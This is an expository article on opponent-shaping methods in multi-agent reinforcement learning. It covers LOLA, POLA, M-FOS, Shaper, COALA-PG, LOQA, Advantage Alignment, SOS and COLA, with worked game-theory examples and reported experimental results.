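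The naive gradient for $r$ is $-y$, so a naive learner reciprocates less and less. The look-ahead term changes this to $-(y + \Delta y)$, which is still negative as long as the predicted chance of cooperation is above zero. The forecast changes the estimated loss in payoff from reciprocating but never turns it into a gain.

The shaping term is $2\eta(2 - r)$, which is always positive. The 2 is the cross-derivative, the number of points each unit of reciprocity adds to the rival's return from cooperating. The factor $2 - r$ is the learner's gain per unit of extra cooperation by the rival. If $r$ and $y$ are both 0.5 and $\eta$ is 1, the naive gradient is −0.5, the look-ahead term is zero and the shaping term is 3, so the learner reciprocates more. Once $r$ passes 0.5, the rival does better by cooperating more, and a naive rival will start to do so.

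This toy game leaves out a lot, including any reciprocity by the rival. But it helps explain why LOLA agents mostly reciprocated in Letcher and colleagues' comparison, while LookAhead agents mostly did not. It also suggests why the original rule could omit the look-ahead term and still produce cooperation.

### What the calculation needs

To compute the shaping term, a learner needs four things:

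- the rival's current parameters, or an estimate of them, because the learner has to evaluate every slope at the rival's present strategy
- the rival's payoff function, because the cross-derivative is a derivative of that payoff
- the rival's learning rule, which LOLA takes to be a naive gradient step
- the rival's learning rate.

The last two are assumptions even when the learner can read everything else. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) note that the assumed learning rate may differ from the real one, and that the assumed rule is wrong whenever the rival is another LOLA learner, which can mislead both learners. The worked example contains this mistake, because each player predicts a naive step but its rival takes a LOLA step.

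The four requirements follow from describing the rival by its parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) gives a more general result. If some state of the rival changes by a rule that the learner can differentiate, the learner's gradient is a direct term, which holds that state fixed, plus a shaping term for the learner's effect on it. In LOLA the state is the rival's parameters. Sane and colleagues instead use other players' beliefs about the learner's hidden role in games such as Avalon, where some players conceal which side they are on. They model those beliefs as following Bayes' rule, so the learner can compute how its actions will shift them without differentiating through anyone's training.

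Similarly, the state could be the mix of types in an evolving population, changing according to the replicator equation. Someone who knew the types' fitnesses could then calculate a shaping term for that population.

### Estimating the slopes from play

Foerster and colleagues could calculate payoffs exactly for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because each strategy was only five numbers. Larger games usually have no payoff formula to differentiate, so a learner has to estimate the slopes by playing many episodes.

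The standard method is a policy gradient. After each episode, the learner calculates how a small change in $x$ would have altered the log-probability of the actions it took. It multiplies that slope by the episode's total payoff and averages the result over many episodes. Actions that usually came with high payoffs then become more likely.

The cross-derivative has a similar estimate, because the two players choose their actions independently:

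$$\frac{\partial^2 V^2}{\partial x\,\partial y} = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{rival}}\;\frac{\partial \log \pi^1}{\partial x}\;\frac{\partial \log \pi^2}{\partial y}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes, $R_{\text{rival}}$ is the rival's total payoff in an episode, and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the probabilities that each player's strategy assigned to the actions that player took. For example, if the rival scores well in episodes where both players happened to cooperate more than usual, this suggests that the learner's cooperation makes cooperating more profitable for the rival.

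The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because it multiplies three quantities that vary from episode to episode. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes, and the noise still hurt performance. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time with exact slopes and 66% with estimated ones. Their average payoff fell from −1.06 to −1.17 a round, still far better than the −1.98 that naive learners got. The exact result appears solid, since Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) got −1.04 when they reran it in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*.

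A later method, introduced in *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018), needs much less data. The learner copies its rival, plays simulated episodes against the copy and trains the copy on them. It then plays the updated copy and differentiates its own payoff back through the copy's training. The usual software shortcut for policy gradients is inaccurate here because it gives correct first derivatives but loses terms when differentiated again. In one of the paper's small examples, the true second derivative is −4 and the shortcut gives −2. With the missing terms restored, agents learned to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma using batches of 64 episodes. The original estimator showed no stable learning with batches that small.

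### Guessing the rival's parameters

The policy-gradient version still requires the rival's parameters, which a real adversary would presumably keep hidden. Opponent modelling replaces them with an estimate. The learner records what its rival did in each situation and fits a model that makes those actions as probable as possible. It refits the model to recent play because the rival keeps changing, and uses the model's parameters in the LOLA update. This removes only the first of the four requirements. Lee and colleagues list LOLA with opponent modelling as still receiving the rival's payoff table and assuming a naive step.

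A fitted model can be good enough when the rival's strategy is simple. Lee and colleagues entered this version of LOLA in an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament, where it had to estimate only a short table of probabilities. It came second of nine methods by average score. In matching pennies it came sixth of seven, although some of the other methods there were trained specifically to exploit learners.

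Foerster and colleagues had earlier tried a harder case, the Coin Game. Two agents, one red and one blue, move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Taking every coin is equivalent to defecting, and if both agents do it, they average zero. Each strategy was a recurrent neural network, a program with a memory of earlier moves and far more than five parameters.

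Naive learners picked up coins without regard to colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time, while those that had to model each other did so about 60% of the time. If a share $s$ of the coins goes to the agent of the matching colour, the two agents together earn $2s - 1$ points per coin. That is 0.6 points at 80% and 0.2 at 60%, so the agents that had to model each other gained about two thirds less from cooperation.

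Foerster and colleagues blame errors in the fitted model. Many different sets of parameters make a neural network behave identically, so a learner can't tell from a rival's behavior which set the rival has. The fitted model therefore adds both noise and bias to the gradients.

Even a model that predicts the rival's behaviour perfectly can still mispredict its next update, because a gradient step depends on how the parameters describe behaviour. Suppose a learner tracks $z = y/2$ instead of $y$. The slope of the rival's payoff is twice as steep in $z$, so the predicted step is twice as large as it would be in $y$. Converting back to $y$ doubles the step again, which makes the prediction four times too large, even though both descriptions fit the rival's behaviour equally well.

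*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters. The researchers gave LOLA agents unlimited data about their rivals in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which removed the noise, and varied only the form of the model. The agents always kept cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation when the model was a plain table of probabilities or a neural network. They did so only 23% of the time when the model was a table whose numbers had been mixed together by a reversible formula. The team's method, POLA, limits how far behaviour moves at each update, rather than how far the parameters move. POLA agents always kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, whichever model they used.

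Zhao and colleagues also cast doubt on the original Coin Game results. The original code had bugs, including one that always settled ties in favour of the red agent, and they concluded that nobody could reproduce the published numbers. In their corrected game, LOLA agents quickly learned to defect even when they could read each other's parameters. They used the DiCE version of LOLA, shorter episodes and a different network, so this isn't a clean retest. Even so, the 80% figure is weak evidence that LOLA works in games of this size.

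Losing access to the rival's parameters may also matter less than the original gap between 80% and 60% suggests. POLA agents learned to cooperate in the corrected game, and they cooperated only slightly less when they had to model each other. So much of that gap could come from LOLA's sensitivity to how it represents its rival, and less of it from the parameters being hidden.

Even with perfect information, the original rule counts the effect of the learner's behaviour on only one of the rival's updates. DiCE can differentiate through several simulated updates in a row, but the computer has to keep all of them in memory. Zhao and colleagues used between two and four in the Coin Game, because more would have required smaller batches and given noisier estimates. Shaping a rival over dozens of updates is easier with methods that don't use derivatives of its learning.

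## Shaping a rival over many updates without derivatives

LOLA calculates how a rival's next update depends on the learner's behaviour, and its successors do this for only a few updates at a time. A learner can instead play against the rival as the rival learns and add up the payoffs. Lu, Willi and colleagues used this idea in M-FOS (*Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, 2022), which treats the rival's whole course of learning as one long episode and scores the learner on its total payoff.

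### The inner and outer loops

M-FOS trains a rule that sets the learner's strategy for each episode in light of what happened before. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the two players' strategies in episode $t$, and let $\theta$ stand for the numbers that define the rule. Training then tries to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} V^1(x_t, y_t)$$

where each $y_t$ is whatever the rival has learned by then. LOLA maximises $V^1(x, y + \Delta y)$, the payoff after one predicted step. The number of the rival's updates over which a strategy is scored is its horizon. The original LOLA rule has a horizon of one, while M-FOS had a horizon of about 100 in the small games.

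The rival adapts in an inner loop, and the rule changes in a slower outer loop:

1. Give both players fresh starting strategies.
2. Play an episode and add the learner's payoff to its total.
3. Let the rival update by its own method, and use the rule to set the learner's next strategy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $T$ episodes have passed.
5. Change $\theta$ to raise the total, then go back to step 1.

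This procedure does not require information about the rival's payoffs, learning rule or learning rate, because the rival does its own learning in step 3. Step 5 can use any method that improves a score by trial and error. M-FOS used the rival's current strategy as input in the small games, but used only past play in the Coin Game.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. LOLA averaged only −1.30 against the same kind of rival, even with exact derivatives. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the rival cooperated often, then alternated between defecting and an extortion-like strategy. The rival kept adjusting too late and ended up with less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

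In matching pennies, LOLA moved towards the equilibrium, where a naive learner could not exploit it, and both players averaged about zero. M-FOS instead kept the naive learner cycling and stayed a step ahead of it, which earned M-FOS 0.20 a round. So a learner that anticipates its rival's adaptation doesn't necessarily end the cycles of an arms race, and with a long enough horizon it may do better by keeping them going.

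### Random variation and selection in the outer loop

Lu and colleagues tried two methods for step 5. One was PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The other was a genetic algorithm, which makes randomly altered copies of candidate rules and keeps those that score best. It had 2,048 candidates and used no gradients at all. These are the average payoffs per round, with the M-FOS agent's first:

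| Rival | Outer loop: PPO | Outer loop: genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |

The genetic algorithm did worse than PPO against naive learners but much better against LOLA. In both cases it scored above the −1 that mutual cooperation would have given. Random variation and selection can therefore discover shaping, as long as fitness is measured over the rival's adaptation. Candidates did not have to forecast anything, because one whose early moves made the rival easier to exploit later got a higher total and left more copies. In the replicator equation, such an effect does not add to fitness.

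One objection is that these candidates received the rival's exact strategy as an input, which is information no organism has. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Shaper that works without it. A single neural network chooses every move and has to infer how the rival is changing from what it observes. It keeps its memory between episodes and loses it only when a new rival arrives.

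Shaper's outer loop uses evolution strategies. The algorithm adds random noise to the network's numbers $\phi$ to make $n$ variants, plays each variant through a rival's whole course of learning, and moves $\phi$ towards the variants that scored well:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\phi + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the random direction of variant $i$, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\alpha$ is the step size. Selection similarly shifts a population's average trait towards the variants that leave more offspring.

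Shaper averaged −0.1 per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and held naive rivals to −2.8, close to the worst possible score of −3. Khan and colleagues also built the dilemma into a grid world, where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact. Both sides gained in this version, with Shaper scoring 22.44 per episode and its rival 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners. M-FOS scored 15.49 in the same game with evolution strategies but only 7.42 with PPO, so evolution strategies were the better method for its outer loop here.

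Memory also mattered. The Good Shepherd, an earlier method, also evaluates a strategy over the rival's whole course of learning, but the strategy stays fixed and can respond at most to the previous round. It did reasonably well in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, scoring −1.0 to its rival's −1.3. In matching pennies, where Shaper scored 0.9, it scored exactly zero because a rival can learn the best reply to any fixed strategy. A genotype that cannot adjust its behaviour while its rival adapts is more like the Good Shepherd than Shaper. Selection over a long horizon might still make it good at encouraging cooperation, but it couldn't keep a rival cycling by itself.

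An agent can score highly against fresh rivals without shaping them. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues found that a trained agent could pick up all the coins before a novice reached them, so the novice hardly learned. They recommend checking that the rival can still learn against an ordinary agent that already knows the game.

### Crediting a move for its effect on the rival

Evolution strategies give each variant a single total score, which doesn't show which moves earned it. A policy gradient credits individual moves, but this is harder when the rival learns from a batch of parallel games, as most learners do, because a move in one game slightly changes the rival's update and therefore how it plays in every game afterwards.

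COALA-PG, from Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, accounts for this. With $B$ parallel games, it gives a move in game $b$ the credit

$$\frac{1}{B}\,R_b^{\text{now}} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B} R_{b'}^{\text{later}}$$

where $R_b^{\text{now}}$ is the learner's payoff in the rest of that game's current episode and $R_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ is its payoff in all later episodes of game $b'$. The update multiplies this credit by the slope of the move's log-probability and adds up the results for every move in every game. Meulemans and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true gradient of the learner's total payoff.

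The policy-gradient version of M-FOS leaves out the first $1/B$, so it overweights the current episode by a factor of $B$. Suppose there are 16 games, and a defection gains the learner 1 point now. If the rival learned from that game alone, the learner would lose 3 points later from its reaction. Because the rival averages over 16 games, it reacts about a sixteenth as strongly, so the learner loses $3/16$ of a point in each game and 3 points across all of them. COALA-PG gives the defection a credit of $(1 - 3)/16$, or about −0.13, and makes it less likely, while M-FOS gives it $1 - 3/16$, or about +0.81, and makes it more likely.

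Meulemans and colleagues saw the same difference when they trained agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with batches of 16. COALA-PG agents got naive rivals to cooperate early on and exploited them towards the end, while M-FOS agents defected from the start and scored less. Meulemans and colleagues had to reconstruct the M-FOS update from its public code and gave it a newer network design. The problem doesn't affect Lu and colleagues' results for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because they calculated those payoffs exactly.

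An evolutionary outer loop also avoids the problem, since a variant's total counts every game equally. This may partly explain why evolution strategies beat PPO in the grid world, although Khan and colleagues attribute the result to the length of the horizon.

### Influencing a rival through its action values

A learner can also shape a rival without following its updates at all. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, assume that the rival already favours actions that pay it well. An action's value, written $Q$, is the total payoff the rival can expect after taking it. LOQA models the probability that the rival chooses action $b$ as

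$$\hat\pi^2(b) = \frac{e^{Q^2(b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{Q^2(b')}}$$

The learner can influence these values because they depend on what it does next. One example uses Foerster and colleagues' payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and a rival that counts only this round and the next. If the learner ignores the rival's move, defecting is worth 1 point more to the rival than cooperating, and the formula gives a 27% chance that the rival cooperates. If the learner will copy the rival's move, cooperating now earns the rival 2 extra points next round. This makes cooperating worth 1 point more than defecting and raises the chance to 73%.

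LOQA still differentiates the rival's estimated action values, but not its learning, so it needs much less computation. In the Coin Game it trained in 2 hours, compared with 8 for POLA, the version of LOLA that limits changes in behaviour. All LOQA runs reached the strictest performance threshold on grids up to six squares wide, while every POLA and M-FOS run failed on grids wider than three. However, Aghajohari and colleagues knew LOQA's results when they set that threshold. LOQA also can't shape a rival whose behaviour doesn't follow its payoffs.

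Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this approach to a small change in an ordinary policy gradient. An advantage $A$ is how much better a move turned out for a player than that player could expect on average in the same situation. Advantage Alignment replaces the learner's advantage at time $t$ with

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

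where $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the learner's and the rival's advantages, $\gamma$ discounts distant rounds and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping.

The sum is positive if recent rounds went well for the learner. A move that benefits the rival now then rewards the rival for its part in those rounds, which makes it more likely to repeat what it did. Suppose cooperating loses the learner 1 point and gives the rival 2, and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. If the sum is +2, the modified advantage is $-1 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 2 = 1$, and the learner cooperates more. If the sum is −2, the modified advantage is −3, and the learner cooperates less. Agents trained this way ended up playing much like tit-for-tat.

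The method is simple enough for large models, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), Duque, Ciuca and colleagues applied it to InvestESG, a simulation in which five companies and three investors face a century of climate risk. Companies can spend capital to reduce the risk, which benefits everyone. The researchers first made this spending 70 times as effective, because the original simulation didn't behave like a social dilemma.

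Advantage Alignment agents finished with more total wealth than PPO agents and the same climate risk, even though they spent less on reducing that risk. Their gain seems to have come more from better timing and sharing the cost than from overcoming an incentive to spend too little.

It's also unclear how much of this was shaping. Early in training, an agent's estimate of its expected payoff lags behind its improving play, so most moves look better than expected. The sum in the formula is then positive on average, so the extra term rewards anything that helps the other players, whatever they did before. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues identify this bias and think it helps agents avoid settling into defection. The agents also trained only with others that used the same method, and all the companies shared one set of parameters.

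### Is it the horizon or the derivative?

The success of the genetic algorithm and Shaper suggests that shaping differs from naive learning in its horizon, not in its use of derivatives through the rival's updates. Meulemans and colleagues proved that COALA-PG's average update equals the derivative of the learner's total payoff through the rival's updates if the learner has no memory of earlier episodes and the simulated naive learners start from the rival's current parameters. Under these conditions, COALA-PG and the DiCE version of LOLA estimate very similar slopes, but COALA-PG does so by observing how payoffs vary with behaviour.

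The same team also trained pairs of LOLA agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma using exact derivatives throughout, but varied how many of the rival's updates each agent differentiated through, from 1 to 20. The agents cooperated when this number was small, but at 20 each tried to extort the other and both scored poorly.

But a long horizon isn't enough by itself. The Good Shepherd gained nothing in matching pennies despite its long horizon, because it had no memory to track its rival. M-FOS also had a long horizon in Meulemans and colleagues' experiment, but it still defected because its update gave too little weight to later episodes.

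Shaping a rival does not always require a long horizon. LOQA and Advantage Alignment rely on an assumption about how the rival responds to its payoffs, instead of scoring a strategy over the rival's later updates. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues proved that LOLA's shaping term can also be written as a product of the two players' advantages, but only under a restrictive condition on how the rival's parameters affect its behaviour.

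The claim that the horizon is decisive therefore needs weakening. A learner can shape a rival only if its updates reflect the rival's response, and a derivative, an assumption about the rival or a long trial can each make this happen. Natural selection uses neither derivatives nor assumptions about rivals, so it depends on a long trial, and the horizon is decisive in the comparison with evolution.

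### What derivatives still buy

Derivatives greatly reduce the number of games a learner needs to play. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA can calculate its update from the two players' current strategies without playing any games. Lu and colleagues' genetic algorithm had to run each of its 2,048 candidates through 100 episodes of a rival's learning, or at least 204,800 episodes per generation.

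The amount of experience needed may rise steeply in larger games. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified M-FOS that stores its estimates in a table. They proved an upper limit on the experience it needs, and this limit grows exponentially with the number of players and with the number of situations and actions in the game. Their experiments in matching pennies also showed exponential growth. The result doesn't rule out methods that need less experience, and Shaper worked in much larger games by using a neural network instead of a table.

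The saving depends on an accurate model of the rival. Meulemans and colleagues point out that detailed derivatives of a wrong model can do more harm than good, and a method that only observes the rival's responses may then work better.

### A rival that starts again

Every outer loop described here also relies on restarting the rival repeatedly. In the experiment with naive rivals in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues trained each COALA-PG agent for 3,000 iterations against 128 rivals at a time. That makes 384,000 learning runs, each 20 episodes long and beginning from one of ten fixed starting points. The agent could learn how a given opening move affects a rival because it could try other openings on the same rival.

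The researchers didn't test COALA-PG against LOLA because they thought COALA-PG would have too great an advantage. It would have met a newly reset LOLA agent again and again, while LOLA would never have seen how COALA-PG changed between those meetings. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA much as it extorts naive learners.

A natural lineage usually goes through its rival's evolution only once. If a parasite strain pushes its hosts towards resistance, the hosts don't return to their earlier state for a different strain to infect. Researchers can restart a simulated virus in this way, but they can't restart a real epidemic.

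The outer loop also gives each candidate its own rival, so the candidate gets the full benefit of making that rival easier to exploit and suffers all the harm of provoking it. In a well-mixed population, competing variants share rivals, so they also share these effects.

Pathogens that pass from host to host may come closer to meeting both conditions. Each new host's immune system begins with little or no experience of the pathogen, and the strain that provokes a response is often the one that faces it. Selection can then act on differences in how strains perform over whole infections, during which the immune system adapts. The conditions hold less well when several strains share a host or when many hosts are already immune.

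## What changes when both sides anticipate

Most experiments so far pitted one shaper against a rival that only adapted. In an arms race, the rival may also acquire the ability to shape, and each learner then becomes a target of the other's shaping. Two shapers can do better or worse than two learners that only adapt, depending on the game and on what each shaper assumes about the other.

### Cycles that die out

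In matching pennies, naive learners keep chasing each other, while LOLA learners mostly stop. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind in the repeated game. With exact slopes, LOLA learners reached the equilibrium of even odds in 98.8% of measurements, and naive learners in none. When the learners had to estimate the slopes from play, the figures were 93.2% for LOLA learners and 13.2% for naive learners.

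This difference doesn't show up in the average payoffs, which were zero for both kinds of pair, but the standard deviation of the payoff per round was 0.37 for naive learners and only 0.02 for LOLA learners. Naive learners drift towards nearly fixed choices, which some other fixed choice always beats, so the advantage keeps switching between them. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA learner holds back from exploiting its rival's bias towards one choice because doing so would make the learner itself easier to exploit after the rival's next update.

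A learner that holds back doesn't always win. In a tournament against other learning methods, LOLA scored highest in the iterated prisoner's dilemma but only around the middle in matching pennies.

In a game of pure conflict, the look-ahead term alone damps the cycles, so this doesn't require shaping either. The steps have to be fairly small, though. Willi and colleagues proved that in the game with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$, LOLA pairs spiral outwards if their learning rate, which each also assumes for the other, is above 1.

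### Populations of anticipating learners

A large population of learners may behave differently from a pair. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, simulated populations of 200,000 agents, each using either naive learning or LOLA with both extra terms. The agents started near an even mix of actions. At every step, the program paired them at random, and each pair played one round and then updated. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not reciprocate.

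These agents learn, but they never reproduce or die, and their learning rules never change. The simulations therefore show how LOLA affects a population that already has it, but not whether natural selection would favour it.

In the stag hunt, an agent scored 1 point for hunting hare whatever its partner did, nothing for hunting stag alone, and $s$ points for hunting stag together. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above $1/s$. When $s$ is 1.8, that threshold is about 56%, slightly above the population's starting point of 50%, so naive learners move towards hunting hare. In a population of LOLA agents, however, every agent ended up hunting stag.

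In the LOLA formula, the shaping term turns the agent towards stag. With even odds, $s = 1.8$ and the learning rates of 1 that the researchers used, the slope of an agent's payoff in its own chance of hunting stag is −0.10. The look-ahead term, which forecasts the partner's step, adds about −0.02 because the partner is drifting towards hare, so forecasting alone would push the agent further from stag. The shaping term adds about 0.20, which makes the total positive.

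In a large population, though, the shaping term credits an agent with a benefit it will hardly ever receive. The agent affects how its present partner updates, but it will almost certainly meet somebody else next time, so other agents get nearly all the benefit of the partner's shift towards stag. The whole population does better because its members all make this mistake. If payoffs decided who reproduced, selection would initially work against the first agents to move towards stag, because when a partner is equally likely to play stag or hare, the average payoff is 0.9 for stag and 1 for hare.

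Bouteiller and colleagues also studied populations that mixed LOLA and naive learners. At $s = 1.8$, the naive learners switched to stag only if LOLA agents made up more than 86% of the population. This threshold fell as $s$ rose and reached zero at $s = 2$, where the naive tipping point is 50%. A small group of anticipating learners could therefore do little to change the outcome unless stag was already nearly attractive enough for naive learners.

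In the version of the Hawk-Dove game considered here, two doves get 1 point each, and two hawks lose 2 points each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 points and the dove gets nothing. At the mixed equilibrium, players choose hawk a third of the time and average 0.67 points a round. Two LOLA learners that trained only with each other settled on choosing hawk 70% of the time, which gives each an average of about −0.47 points a round.

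A population of LOLA agents avoided this outcome. Like the naive population, it split into agents that nearly always played hawk and others that nearly always played dove, and its average strategy matched the equilibrium. The LOLA agents committed to one action sooner than the naive ones, but their population average took longer to settle. In mixed populations, neither kind of learner was more likely to become a hawk.

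Bouteiller and colleagues attribute the equilibrium average to random pairing, since fixed pairs would each have settled on one hawk and one dove. The softmax rule probably also weakened LOLA's bias. A softmax learner that has almost settled on one action barely changes its behavior, so a LOLA agent paired with one predicts almost no response and gains little from trying to influence that learner.

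The contrast was sharpest in rock-paper-scissors. Naive agents split into three groups of about equal size, one nearly always playing rock, one paper and one scissors. After about 4,000 steps, chance had slightly unbalanced the groups. A few agents kept switching to whichever action beat the largest group, until a different group became the largest and the cycle repeated. LOLA agents quickly converged on playing each action a third of the time, and they led the rest of the population to do the same even when 70% of it was naive.

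LOLA therefore removed the differences between agents that naive learning had kept, although the average strategy was about the same in both populations. Each LOLA agent instead randomised its own moves. The loss would matter in an evolving population, because selection can act only on differences between individuals. If the game changed, a population of identical randomisers could not respond until new mutations arose.

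In the naive result, the three groups lasted because softmax learners hardly respond to payoffs once they are nearly certain of a choice. Organisms keep their type because they inherit it, so the naive result is not a close model of biological diversity either.

### The Tandem game

Letcher and colleagues built the Tandem game to show how much two LOLA learners can lose by each treating the other as naive. Two riders face opposite ways on a tandem bicycle and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but they waste effort unless one gives way to the other. Their losses, which they try to make small, are

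$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y$$

The slope of each rider's loss with respect to its own force is $2(x+y) - 2$, so naive learners stop changing wherever $x + y = 1$. Their losses then add up to zero, but the riders could reduce the total to its minimum of −0.5 if $x + y = 0.5$.

The original LOLA rule adds its shaping term to this slope. If the first rider pedals harder, a naive rival will ease off, and that would reduce the first rider's loss. With a look-ahead rate of $\eta$, which is the learning rate that each rider assumes for the other, the condition for coming to rest is

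$$2(x+y) - 2 - 4\eta(x+y) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x+y = \frac{1}{1-2\eta}$$

At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the sum is 1.25 and the total loss is 0.625. Each rider pedals harder to make the other give way, but neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". At the rest point, each rider predicts that its rival is about to ease off by 0.05, but the rival stays where it is. Nothing in the rule corrects this error, so the riders repeat it at every step.

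If only one rider used LOLA, it would be right to assume that the other was a naive learner. The sum of the two forces would settle at about 1.11, but the LOLA rider's force would keep rising at every step while the naive rider's fell by the same amount. This would continue without end because the game sets no limit on either force. LOLA thus lets a rider exploit a naive rival, but two riders who both use it end up worse off than two naive learners.

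### Three repairs and what they leave unsolved

Letcher and colleagues' remedy is Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which multiplies the shaping term by a number $p$ between 0 and 1 and recalculates $p$ at every step. The LookAhead update uses a forecast of the rival's step without shaping it. If the shaping term points against this update, SOS lowers $p$ until the combined update no longer does. Near a point where naive learners would stop, SOS also limits $p$ to the squared length of the naive gradient, so shaping fades out as the players approach that point.

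SOS provably converges to a stable rest point of naive learning if it starts close enough to one and the learning rate is small enough. In 300 runs of the Tandem game, SOS pairs ended with an average loss of zero. LOLA pairs averaged 4/9 per rider, which is more than the calculation above gives because Letcher and colleagues' version of LOLA keeps the look-ahead term. SOS did as well as LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so it could still shape its opponent's learning.

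SOS limits the damage from a false model without correcting the model. It also calculates $p$ from both players' gradients, so it describes a joint procedure, which a rider that wanted to exploit the other would have no reason to follow. Returning to $x + y = 1$ only restores the naive result, which is still worse than the best the riders could do together.

Willi and colleagues tried to correct the learner's model of its rival. In one approach, a second-order LOLA learner assumes that its rival uses ordinary LOLA, a third-order learner assumes a second-order rival, and so on. If the predictions converge as the order rises, two learners at the limit predict each other correctly. But the predictions don't always converge. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, starting from $x + y = 1$, an ordinary LOLA rider would increase its force by 4, a second-order rider by 12 and a third-order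 rider by 28.

Their method, COLA, skips the ladder. It looks for two update functions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that are each correct given the other:

$$f_1 = -\alpha\,\nabla_1 L^1(\theta^1,\, \theta^2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\alpha\,\nabla_2 L^2(\theta^1 + f_1,\, \theta^2)$$

Here $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the players' parameters, and $\alpha$ is both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate. COLA trains a neural network for each function until the two sides of each equation are nearly equal. In the game with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$, linear update functions that satisfy these equations converge for any $\alpha$, whereas pairs of LOLA learners diverge when $\alpha$ is high.

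Researchers had suspected that LOLA's false model caused its arrogance. Willi and colleagues showed that the arrogance survives when both models are correct. These are the rest points in the Tandem game at a look-ahead rate of 0.1, calculated from the formulas for each method:

| Pair of learners | $x+y$ at rest | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, LookAhead or SOS | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, shaping term only | 1.25 | 0.63 |
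| LOLA, both terms | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| LOLA, both terms, no Taylor approximation | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| COLA | 1.17 | 0.40 |

COLA doesn't use the Taylor approximation, so the fairest comparison is with the row above it. Correct mutual prediction removes about half of the loss in that row, so error explains only part of the arrogance. The rest of the loss remains because each rider correctly predicts that if it pushes, its rival will ease off, and if it eases off, its rival will push harder, so neither has a reason to back down.

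Consistency can still improve outcomes. In one version of the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and a responder who rejects the unfair split leaves both with nothing. Every method tested reached the unfair split when the look-ahead rate was low, but only COLA reliably reached the fair one when the rate was high. In Chicken, where a crash is catastrophic for both drivers, COLA pairs swerved at high look-ahead rates, while SOS and the usual form of LOLA crashed.

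COLA's equations can have more than one solution, and Willi and colleagues leave open whether every game has at least one. They tested COLA only on small two-player games, and it needs both players' payoff functions and parameters. Even in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the two sides of its equations still differed noticeably at a high look-ahead rate.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies mutual prediction using Bayesian agents that model themselves as part of the world they predict. They predict each other consistently under a "grain of truth" condition, which roughly means that each agent initially gives some probability to the true account of that world. But consistent prediction alone wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, given what happens in the Tandem game.

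POLA corrects a different error, LOLA's dependence on how the learner represents its rival. At each update, a POLA learner looks for new behaviour that minimises

$$L^1(\text{new behaviour},\ \text{rival's predicted response}) + \beta\, D(\text{old behaviour},\ \text{new behaviour})$$

where $D$ measures how much the behaviour changes and $\beta$ sets the penalty for changing it. POLA predicts the rival's response with a similar formula. Zhao and colleagues showed that LOLA is what remains after replacing the losses with straight-line approximations and measuring the change in parameters instead of behaviour.

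In versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different rewards for cooperation, LOLA agents that stored their strategies as tables always learned to reciprocate if the game was a true dilemma, but those that used neural networks often failed when the reward was relatively small. POLA agents learned to reciprocate with either representation. They also cooperated much more reliably than LOLA agents when their strategies could depend on the whole history of play, and they usually defected against a rival that always defected.

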